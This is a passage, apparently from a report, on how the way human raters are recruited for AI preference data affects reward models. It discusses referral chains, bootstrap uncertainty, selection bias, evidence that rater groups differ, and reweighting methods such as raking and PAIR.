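A company can limit how many people each rater recruits. Goel and Salganik wanted studies to give each participant fewer than the usual three recruitment coupons, but they acknowledged that chains die out with too few coupons because some participants recruit nobody. In the Mexican study, a third of participants recruited nobody.

Starting more chains avoids some of that difficulty. In the table above, one chain of 511 people is worth 130 independent participants. Eight separate chains of 63 people, 504 in total, would be worth about 245 if the company chose the eight seeds independently and at random. If all eight seeds came from the same forum, the chains would be more like eight branches of one chain. This is another reason to follow Gile and Handcock's advice to choose seeds from every part of the population.

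Extra seeds don't help much if they recruit nobody. *Does size really matter?* reports a study of gay, bisexual and other men who have sex with men in Vancouver, and recalculates its results without the seeds that produced few recruits. When only chains of more than two waves were kept, the estimated share of men with HIV rose from 26.7 to 29.1 percent, a small change compared with an interval about 12 points wide.

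The company should also cap the size of each chain. In the earlier example, ten equal chains of 20 raters made 10,000 comparisons, worth about 400 independent ones. Suppose one chain grew to 110 raters, just over half the pool, as the largest British chain did, and the other nine had ten each. The average rater would then have 64 chain-mates instead of 19. With the same correlations, the design effect would be about 70, and the comparisons would be worth about 143 independent ones. A cap of 20 would prevent this, although the company would have to turn away willing recruits and find new seeds to replace them.

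If the company knows which groups its users fall into, it can change the referral request. *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (Khabbazian, Hanlon and colleagues, 2016) describes a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides which of two communities each participant should recruit from. Applied to work and home users, this would raise referrals between the groups from 10 to 50 percent and reduce λ₂ from 0.8 to 0, as long as every rater knew someone suitable in both groups and followed the instruction.

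Their main proposal, anti-cluster sampling, is for organisers who don't know where the divisions are. A coin toss decides whether participants are asked to refer contacts who know few of their other contacts, or contacts who know many people the participant doesn't. Participants don't have to list their friends. Inside a close community, a person's friends tend to know one another, so both requests favour ties that lead out of it.

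In an idealised network of two equal, tightly knit communities, λ₂ under ordinary referral approaches 1 as ties between the communities become rare. Under anti-cluster sampling, λ₂ approaches 1/3, which would put Rohe's threshold at nine recruits per person. Khabbazian and colleagues also simulated using both methods to estimate the share of boys in the four largest Add Health networks. An anti-cluster sample of 5 percent of the students often gave estimates about as consistent as those from an ordinary sample twice as large.

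These were simulations in which every participant understood the request and complied. Khabbazian and colleagues say the method needs more work before anyone uses it in the field, partly because a harder request may produce fewer referrals. The method also changes who is likely to be invited, so the usual weights based on number of contacts no longer apply. To calculate the correct weights, the company would have to ask raters which of their contacts know each other. A simpler request, which Khabbazian and colleagues mention but do not analyse, is to invite somebody who doesn't know the person who referred you. A company could easily add that to a referral page and see whether its referral chains began to mix more.

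### Resampling whole chains and whole raters

After recruitment, the company can estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures how much the result varies. Each resample must draw whole referral chains, keeping every rater in a chain and every comparison those raters made. With ten chains, the company draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent confidence interval.

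Suppose the ten chains of 20 raters chose the shorter answer in 70, 66, 62, 60, 58, 57, 54, 50, 46 and 42 percent of their comparisons. The average is 56.5 percent. The interval depends heavily on what the company redraws:

| What the company redraws | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Single comparisons | 55.5% to 57.5% |
| Whole raters, if answers by one rater have a correlation of 0.1 | 54% to 59% |
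| Whole chains | 51% to 62% |

Redrawing single comparisons treats all 10,000 as independent. Redrawing raters accounts for each person's consistent taste, but still treats raters in the same chain as independent of each other. Only the last interval includes the differences between chains, and it is probably still a little too narrow because there are only ten chains.

The tree bootstrap, which the study of Bangladeshi garment workers used, also redraws recruits within each chain. Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020), in *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*, proved that it estimates uncertainty correctly in large samples when every participant recruits the same number of people. In Rohe's simulations, its intervals were too wide when λ₂ was low and too narrow when it was high. Rohe's own version uses a table of which groups recruit which. Its 90 percent intervals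 contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time across the simulated settings, while the rate for the older single-chain method fell as low as 10 percent. But it requires the organiser to choose the grouping that divides the network, and a company may not know which grouping does.

All of these methods need a rater code on every comparison and a chain or recruiter code for every rater. If the chain and recruiter codes are missing, the company can resample whole forums or vendors instead. If three chains supply nearly the entire pool, as in Britain, resampling them produces an unreliable interval, and publishing the three results side by side is more informative. Like a comparison of recruitment trees, resampling misses any bias that all the chains share, such as bias from a single starting forum.

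## Checking whether the pool's make-up changes the preference data

A bias that every chain shares also remains however large the pool gets. The size of the bias depends on how unevenly people entered the pool and on whether those most likely to enter hold different opinions from everyone else. Survey statisticians have a formula that combines these two factors.

### An identity for the bias

Let pₖ be person k's inclusion probability and yₖ the rating that person would give, and let p̄ and ȳ be the averages of these over the whole population. Each rating appears in the pool with probability pₖ, so the unweighted average of a large pool comes close to

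Σpₖyₖ ÷ Σpₖ

Dividing top and bottom by the number of people in the population turns this into the average of pₖyₖ divided by p̄. Subtracting the true average ȳ leaves the bias:

bias = (average of pₖyₖ − p̄ȳ) ÷ p̄ = Cov(p, y) ÷ p̄

The expression in brackets is the covariance between inclusion probability and rating. It is positive if people who are more likely than average to join tend to give higher ratings, and zero if likelihood of joining and rating are unrelated. An unusual pool therefore does not distort the results for a question on which its members agree with everyone else, though it may distort them for other questions.

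Suppose group A makes up half the population but 70 percent of the pool.

| | Share of population | Share of pool | Prefer answer X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Group B | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The pool favours X, at 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = 54.5 percent. The population doesn't, at 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 30 = 47.5 percent. The identity gives the same difference of 7 points. Members of A are 1.4 times as likely as the average person to be in the pool, and members of B 0.6 times as likely. A's support for X is 17.5 points above the population's and B's is 17.5 points below, so

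Cov(p, y) = 0.5 × 0.4p̄ × 0.175 + 0.5 × (−0.4p̄) × (−0.175) = 0.07p̄

and dividing by p̄ leaves 0.07. With two groups there is a shortcut, which is to multiply A's excess share of the pool (20 points) by the difference in opinion (35 points). If B also preferred X at 65 percent, the bias would be zero.

The covariance depends on who joins within each group as well as on the groups' shares of the pool. If the members of A who joined through friends like X more than the rest of A do, the bias grows even though A's share stays at 70 percent. In the extreme case, people join because of the opinion itself. Bethlehem's *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (2009), which applies the identity to surveys that anyone can join, describes a Dutch book prize decided by an online vote in 2005. Bible societies and Christian media campaigned for a new translation of the Bible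 that was not among the nominees, and 72 percent of the more than 90,000 voters chose it.

Bethlehem also shows that the bias can be no larger than the standard deviation of the ratings times √(1/p̄ − 1). For a random sample in which 70 percent of people respond, the limit is 0.65 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to complete, it is 8.61. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so the limits for such answers are about 33 percentage points for the random sample and 430 for the web survey. A percentage can't be off by more than 100 points, so the formula sets no useful limit on the web survey's error. Most rater pools are an even smaller fraction of their target population.

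A very weak link between joining and opinion is enough to do damage. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains an exact form of the identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation between the rating and being in the sample. In surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, ρ for voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. That was enough to make 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 voters who all answered truthfully.

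In the example of groups A and B, suppose the pool has 200 raters and the population is 100,000. A bias of 7 points corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.006, yet it makes the pool no more accurate than a random sample of about 50 people. Recruiting 20,000 raters by the same route would leave the equivalent random sample at about 50. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, the usual effective sample size does not account for this kind of bias, so a pool can be much less accurate than its design effect suggests.

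### What one reward model learns from two groups

A reward model fitted to the pool's comparisons of X and Y learns the gap in reward that best explains the overall split.

| Whose comparisons | Prefer X | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | 54.5% | 0.18 in favour of X |
| The population | 47.5% | 0.10 in favour of Y |
| Group A alone | 65% | 0.62 in favour of X |
| Group B alone | 30% | 0.85 in favour of Y |

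Training on the pool's preference data pushes the language model towards X for everyone, including the 70 percent of group B who prefer Y. The small gap of 0.18 could also be misread as a sign that raters hardly cared which answer they got, when both groups had clear and opposite preferences. Correcting the pool's make-up would reverse the sign of the gap, but the new gap of 0.10 would describe neither group any better.

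Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that two populations with very different preferences can produce the same ranking. They imagine two populations ranking six chatbots, a to f. In one, 60 percent of people rank them from a down to f and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. In the other, opinions are scattered, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Every head-to-head comparison comes out the same in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. A top three of a, b and c includes everyone's favourite in the scattered population, but it offers 40 percent of the divided population only the three chatbots they like least.

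Testing the reward model on unseen comparisons won't reveal either problem if they came from the same pool. A model that predicts 54.5 percent support for X will look accurate, because 54.5 percent of the test comparisons favour X. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases caused by raters' state while they work. The size of those biases is unknown, but the argument applies to anything the raters have in common.

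### Do groups of raters really differ?

The example assumed a 35-point difference between groups. Much of the early evidence on real differences comes from research on offensive language, which compared demographic or political groups. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans recruited through MTurk to rate the same 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these five as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and the correlation with conservatism was −0.44. Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5).

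In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, which is closer to how companies label data. For the anti-Black posts, ratings were much more weakly associated with raters' beliefs than in the first study, and had no significant association with their politics, gender or race. In both studies, beliefs were a better guide to ratings than demographics were, but a company is less likely to know its raters' beliefs.

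*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool, all assembled by a vendor. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments. On average, the pools' ratings barely differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. But for about 12 percent of comments, the average from the African American or LGBTQ pool was at least 1 point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed.

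Some of that disagreement must be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average ratings from two sets of five raters drawn from the same pool would differ by at least one point more than a tenth of the time. Comparing two control pools with each other would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on averages, because differences that cancel out over 25,500 comments can still change the labels of individual comments.

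For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another was seven places higher among those in Africa. But rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, and participants wrote their own prompts, so these shifts may partly reflect chance or differences in topic.

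Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from their American sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and looked at how the rest of the sample had rated it. When the group was all men, the sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when the group was representative. When the group was all White, average satisfaction tended to be higher, but non-White participants were worse off. When people compared four models, no model was the favourite of more than 45 percent of those who saw it.

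A more recent dataset, Community Alignment, makes it easier to separate differences between raters from differences between topics. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform and collected 233,319 comparisons (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
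| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The overlap in the last row lets researchers see how different people judge the same answers. The dataset also has subsets, totalling 2,215 people, that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country.

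For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four model-generated answers, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first.

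Raters can only disagree about differences between the answers they see. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one group of users wants a religious reply to a message about a loss, and another wants a secular one. If every answer is secular, the two groups may well choose alike, and a company could wrongly conclude that its pool's make-up doesn't matter. To address this, the researchers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets that included a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. They used this method to produce the answers in Community Alignment.

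### Following the difference into a trained model

A difference in ratings matters to users only if it changes how the model behaves. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) gave an early sign that it can. In that study, people compared how a moderator should treat two sentences. Their answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, and classifiers trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test.

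Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on language models, described in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

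The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Models trained on ratings from | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
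| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people, compared with Black people | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the make-up of the pool did affect the models' behaviour. The way ratings were combined had a larger effect. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority vote for each answer reduced it by only 0.158. This difference was more than twice the one between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

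The emotional awareness results are harder to interpret. Black participants had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, but GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, gave lower marks to models trained on those participants' ratings. The experiment shows that the trained models differed, but Black users might not agree that the models trained on Black participants' ratings were worse.

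Ali and colleagues chose a subject likely to divide people and collected answers from a model without safety training, so the effects might be smaller for ordinary requests. They also compared demographic groups, but a company with a referral scheme needs to compare people who joined in different ways.

### Why demographics predict individuals so poorly

Other research suggests that demographics hardly matter. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict each person's ratings, sometimes giving it the person's age, gender, race and education.

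Demographic information made almost no difference to the model's predictions of ratings by people it had not seen in training. For people it had seen, demographics helped a little, but an ID number alone helped much more. The improvement from demographics was concentrated among people with a unique combination of traits. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that the model was using the traits to recognise individuals and had learned very little about how groups rate.

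Some models have predicted ratings better when given raters' demographics. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses different parts of its network depending on the rater's demographics. It beat competing models for every demographic group on a dataset of toxicity ratings from diverse raters who agreed little. Such a model has less to learn from demographics when they have little influence on the ratings.

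Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They divide a person's rating of a text into the average rating, a shift that people with the same demographics share, and a remainder specific to that person. In their three datasets, the remainder was by far the largest source of disagreement. No single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups.

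Such small percentages can occur even when the differences between groups are large. If two groups are the same size, and support for answer X is δ/2 above one half in one group and δ/2 below it in the other, the variance between the groups is (δ/2)². The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits people evenly is 1/4, so group membership explains a share δ² of the variation. If that share is 2 percent, the difference in support between the groups, δ, is √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The table applies this calculation to the highest figure for each dataset and shows how the difference would affect a pool in which one group has 70 percent of the places.

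| Dataset | Most that one trait explains | Equivalent difference between two groups | Bias in a 70/30 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 25 points | 5 points |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 16 points | 3 points |
| DICES | 1.7% | 13 points | 3 points |

These conversions are rough, since real traits often have more than two values and the published figures cover many texts, but they show why the two kinds of finding can both be true. With a 16-point difference, someone who knew a rater's group could guess their answer correctly 58 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. In an average over thousands of raters, individual differences mostly cancel out, but the 16-point gap between the groups remains.

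Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they gave language models the raters' demographics and asked them to reason about the effect on ratings. The models' accuracy on individual ratings rose only from 58.7 to 58.8 percent, but their squared error in predicting a text's average rating fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that improvement came from better estimates of how people in general would react, so the drop in error overstates how well the models predicted group differences.

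A company still can't ignore its pool's make-up even if demographics turn out to explain little. Orlikowski and colleagues predicted people's ratings much better from knowing who each person was than from demographics, which suggests that people have consistent tastes that aren't explained by age, gender, race and education. Referral can concentrate such tastes in a pool, and the weaker their link with demographics, the less a demographic check can reveal that concentration.

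### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

How much the pool's make-up matters depends on what the company asks raters to judge. A pharmacist can look up whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. Whether it should have added a warning is a judgment about harm, and whether the warning sounded cold is a matter of taste. Raters who disagree with the reference book about the dose are wrong, and the company can train, replace or overrule them. It has good reason to want a pool with unusually many pharmacists for that task. Raters can't look up whether the warning was needed or sounded cold, so the pool's average judgment is the only standard for training the reward model.

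Many tasks involve more than one judgment. A rater who chooses between two answers about a medicine may be responding to the dose, the warning and the tone at once. Asking about each separately would let the company see where groups disagree.

Judgments of what people see or hear probably fall somewhere in between. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) reports a test that researchers ran five times on MTurk and five times on Prolific, with new participants each time. Scores for the same clips had an average correlation of 0.94 between the platforms, but Prolific participants gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze. A high correlation does not rule out such a difference, because the correlation would still be perfect if one platform's participants scored every clip one point lower.

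### Comparing recruitment sources on the same items

A company can run a similar test on its own pool if it has recorded whether each rater joined through a friend, a forum, an advert or another source. It can't assign raters to a source after they have joined, but it can give each one a random selection from the same set of comparisons, in random order, with the same instructions and pay, and over the same few weeks. Any difference between the sources then reflects who the raters are rather than what they rated, whereas PRISM mixes the effects of people and topics.

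A difference in preferences between pools may still have nothing to do with opinion. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes the same five-minute survey run on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 American participants on each. The researchers' checks flagged 8 percent of the Prolific participants for using a language model to answer, compared with 83.7 percent on MTurk. On MTurk, 40.8 percent of participants also came from closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, while nobody on Prolific did. If the survey had asked about preferences, a difference between the platforms might have reflected how many answers came from language models.

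Mixing in some items with known answers helps to separate these explanations:

| Items with a known answer | Items of taste, values or harm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | Sources agree | Source makes little difference to these items |
| Sources agree | Sources differ | Raters from different sources hold different opinions |
| Sources differ | Sources agree | Skill or care differs, but has little effect on matters of taste |
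| Sources differ | Sources differ | Skill, care or AI use may account for some or all of the gap |

To check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the company can shuffle the source labels a thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. Each shuffle should keep a rater's answers together and keep known referral chains whole. The overall average can hide differences that cancel out. For example, forum recruits might prefer the shorter answer to coding questions and the longer one to medical questions. The company should therefore also calculate the average size of the gap on individual items, ignoring its direction, and use the same shuffles to find how large that figure would be by chance.

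The test needs many raters, and preferably many chains. Suppose 100 raters from a forum and 100 from an advert each make 50 comparisons, and the company measures how often they choose the shorter answer. If two answers by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the margin of error on the difference between the sources is about 5 points, and the test would usually detect a real difference of 7 points. If the raters also came in chains of 20, with a correlation of 0.02 between answers by different members of a chain, the margin would be about 10 points, and the test would usually miss that difference.

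A company that finds a difference can repeat the experiment by Ali and colleagues, using recruitment sources instead of demographic groups. It would train one reward model on the forum recruits' comparisons and another on the same number from the advert recruits, then count how often the two models score different answers highest on new prompts. As a baseline, it would also split all the raters randomly into two halves and train a model on each half's comparisons, because models trained on different data always score answers somewhat differently. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison of raters recruited by different routes.

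The company can't tell from comparing the forum and advert groups which one is closer to its users, or whether both are far from them. To find out, it also has to give the items to a random sample from its list of users, as in the earlier check on answers X and Y.

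## Reweighting ratings, and what weights cannot repair

If a company finds that its pool of raters differs from its users, it can recruit more raters or give some existing ratings more weight. Polling organisations have long weighted responses this way. Weighting costs little, but it corrects only for differences that the company has recorded.

### Matching known shares

The simplest method is post-stratification. The company sorts its raters into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

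weight = the group's share of the population ÷ its share of the pool

In the earlier example, group A makes up half the population but 70 percent of the pool. Suppose the pool has 1,000 raters, and each compares answers X and Y once.

| | Raters | Weight | Weighted raters | Prefer X | Weighted votes for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 | 500 | 65% | 325 |
| Group B | 300 | 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 | 500 | 30% | 150 |
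| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | | 475 |

Support for X falls from 54.5 to 47.5 percent, so X loses its majority.

The weighted figure is also less precise, because half of it now depends on 300 people. If ratings are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n ratings has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives an approximation named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

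effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw² = 1,000² ÷ (700 × 0.714² + 300 × 1.667²) ≈ 840

Weighting therefore reduces this company's effective sample size by 160 raters. If the raters were also recruited through referral chains with a design effect of 3, it would fall further, to roughly 280.

### Raking and multilevel regression

Sorting people by several traits at once soon produces too many groups. Two sexes, three age bands, four levels of education and five countries make 120 groups, so 1,000 raters would average about eight per group, and some groups would probably be empty.

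Raking avoids this by using only the population totals for each trait. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes the procedure. The researcher adjusts the weights until the first trait matches the population, then adjusts them for the second. The second adjustment usually disturbs the match on the first trait, so the researcher repeats the adjustments until all the totals match.

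The combinations of traits may still be wrong. Suppose half the population belongs to group A, half is under 40, and the two traits are unrelated. In the company's pool, members of A tend to be under 40. The table shows the four combinations per 1,000 people.

| | Pool | Pool after raking | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 40 | 500 | 345 | 250 |
| A, 40 and over | 200 | 155 | 250 |
| B, under 40 | 100 | 155 | 250 |
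| B, 40 and over | 200 | 345 | 250 |

After raking, each group and each age band adds up to the correct total of 500, but there are still too many young members of A. This doesn't bias the estimate of support for X if age shifts support by the same amount in both groups, but it does if young members of A have a preference that neither age nor group explains alone. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) cites research that found this kind of problem in polls for the 2016 US presidential election, where much of the error came from weights that ignored education or how it combined with race.

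Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, handles small groups differently. The researcher first fits a model that predicts each group's opinion from its traits, then averages the predictions using the groups' shares of the population. In the first step, a small group borrows information from similar groups. Roughly,

group estimate = (n/σ² × the group's own average + 1/τ² × the prediction from its traits) ÷ (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

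where n is the number of raters in the group, σ² is the variance of one answer and τ is how far groups typically stray from the predictions. Say a group has four raters, who all prefer X, while its traits predict 30 percent support. With σ² = 0.21 and τ = 0.1, the estimate is 41 percent. If the group had 400 raters, its own average would count for 95 percent of the estimate. A group with no raters simply gets the prediction, which may be a poor guess.

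MRP requires a separate model for every question, but one set of raking weights works for all of them, so a company with thousands of different prompts would probably find raking easier.

### Weights in the training of a reward model

Training a reward model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the recorded choices. Each comparison normally counts equally. To apply the weights, the company multiplies each comparison's loss by the weight w of the person who made it:

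loss = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

In the example, let g be the reward for X minus the reward for Y. The weighted loss is −475 log σ(g) − 525 log σ(−g). It is smallest when σ(g) = 0.475, which gives g = ln(0.475/0.525) = −0.10. The weights therefore move the best-fitting gap from 0.18 in favour of X to 0.10 in favour of Y.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as an attempt to approximate the preferences of a target population, with the recorded labels as samples from it. For a lopsided pool, that description fits only with suitable weights. Weights can also serve purposes other than matching a population's shares. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models to train specialised models from mixed sources.

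The company also has to account for how many comparisons each rater makes. Suppose members of A make 100 comparisons each and members of B make 50. If every comparison carries its rater's full weight, group A still supplies two-thirds of the weighted data, and support for X is 53.3 percent. Dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that person made returns support to 47.5 percent.

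Few machine-learning researchers seem to do any of this. In their course on data collection, Eckman and colleagues state that researchers typically make no adjustment for unrepresentative samples. One obstacle is that large projects collect only about three labels per item, too few to represent a population on that item. If three raters are drawn at random from the 70/30 pool, all three belong to group A about a third of the time, leaving no ratings from B to weight. A weighted loss partly solves this problem, unlike a weighted vote on each item, because the reward model can learn B's preferences from similar items.

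### What has to be true

Weighting gives the right average only if the company has recorded the traits that matter and knows how common they are in the target population. Census figures may not show this, since a chatbot's users can differ a good deal from a country's adults. Every group must also be present in the pool, because an absent group has no ratings to weight.

The hardest condition to meet is that, within each group, the people in the pool must resemble those outside it. Hartman and Huang give the standard notation:

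Y ⊥ S | X

Reweighting works only if, among people with the same recorded traits X, a person's opinion Y is unrelated to whether they are in the sample, S. Nobody can confirm this from the pool alone, because it contains no ratings from people outside it.

Suppose the condition fails in group B because the company found most of those raters on a forum.

| | Share of B in the pool | Share of B in the population | Prefer X |
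|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Everyone else in B | 20% | 80% | 10% |

In the pool, 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30 percent of group B prefers X, as before, but in the population the figure is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 10 = 15 percent. True support for X is therefore 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 15 = 40 percent, and weighting has reduced the error by about half, from 14.5 points to 7.5. The company would not notice the remaining error, and its 95 percent interval of about 44 to 51 percent would exclude the true figure.

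A hidden trait like this is plausible in a rater pool, because Yin and colleagues found that connections among Mechanical Turk workers clustered by forum but not consistently by age or education.

If the company had recorded forum membership and knew its share of the population, it could repair the estimate, but the 60 raters in B who don't use the forum would each need a weight of 6.67. Together they would make up 40 percent of the weighted sample, and the effective sample size, by Kish's formula, would drop to 326. Survey researchers often trim extreme weights to limit this loss. Here, capping the weights at 3 would give an estimate of 48.5 percent, slightly worse than ignoring the forum, because group B would again count for too little.

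Weighting can even make an accurate estimate wrong. If 44 percent of group B in the population preferred X, the true overall figure would be 54.5 percent, the same as in the unweighted pool. Two errors would have cancelled out, and weighting would correct only one of them.

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making nonprobability samples more representative also assume that people answered correctly, yet online opt-in surveys contain a lot of measurement error. False information about raters' traits matters more after weighting. If 30 of the 300 raters listed under B really belonged to A and shared A's opinions, B's apparent support for X would rise from 30 to 33.5 percent and the weighted estimate from 47.5 to about 49 percent.

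### How much weighting helped in opt-in panels

Mercer and colleagues measured how well weighting works in practice for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 2016 they collected over 30,000 interviews from three vendors of opt-in panels, which closely resemble the platforms that supply many AI raters. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, such as rates of smoking and voting.

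| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 8.4 points |
| Raking on age, sex, race, education and region | 7.7 points |
| Raking on those and four political traits | 6.3 points |
| The best of all the methods tested | 6.0 points |

The best method removed only about 30 percent of the error. Elaborate techniques, including machine learning, improved on raking by 0.3 points at most, while adding political traits such as party and voter registration to the weighting reduced the error by 1.4 points on average. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the error after raking was still 6.3 points.

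The benefit depended on the question. For measures of political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it by 2.9 points, and the fuller set reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finance, the extra traits made the estimates slightly worse.

Demographic weights might do more for a badly unbalanced rater pool. Mercer and colleagues had asked the vendors to fill demographic quotas, which left less for the weights to correct. The benchmarks are also estimates. Still, even with the quotas, the unweighted figure for tablet ownership was off by 20 points, and the one for having volunteered in the past year by 29. People who join panels evidently differ from others of the same age and education, including in their use of technology, which should concern anyone who asks them to judge chatbots.

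### PAIR: repeating the labels of scarce raters

Eckman and colleagues also used their simulation of lenient and strict raters to test Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which applies post-stratification to training data. PAIR copies labels from under-represented raters until the groups reach the right proportions, so the training software needs no changes.

To simulate the two equal groups, the researchers started with the share of real labellers who had called each tweet offensive. They treated this share as a probability, lowering it for lenient raters and raising it by the same amount for strict ones. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They then drew labels for four training sets from these probabilities.

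| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

In the smaller unbalanced set, lenient raters supply two-thirds of the labels, so their weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 and strict raters' weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each strict label appears twice.

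The researchers trained a RoBERTa language model on each set five times, with different random seeds. For offensive language, PAIR corrected the poor calibration of the unbalanced sets. With PAIR, the gap between the average predicted probability and the average labelling rate across all tweets stayed close to the representative model's, however much the two types of rater differed. The F1 scores, which depend on classifying individual tweets correctly, hardly differed between the four sets.

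So replication corrected the overall rate without clearly improving decisions about individual tweets. Eckman and colleagues also measured calibration error tweet by tweet, and the results followed the same pattern as F1. This matters for reward models, which have to rank particular answers.

The results for hate speech were too unstable to show a benefit. Over much of the range, even the representative model had a larger calibration gap than the others, and PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy. But on the 360 tweets that had closely divided the original labellers, the representative and adjusted sets seemed to do better than the unbalanced ones on both measures.

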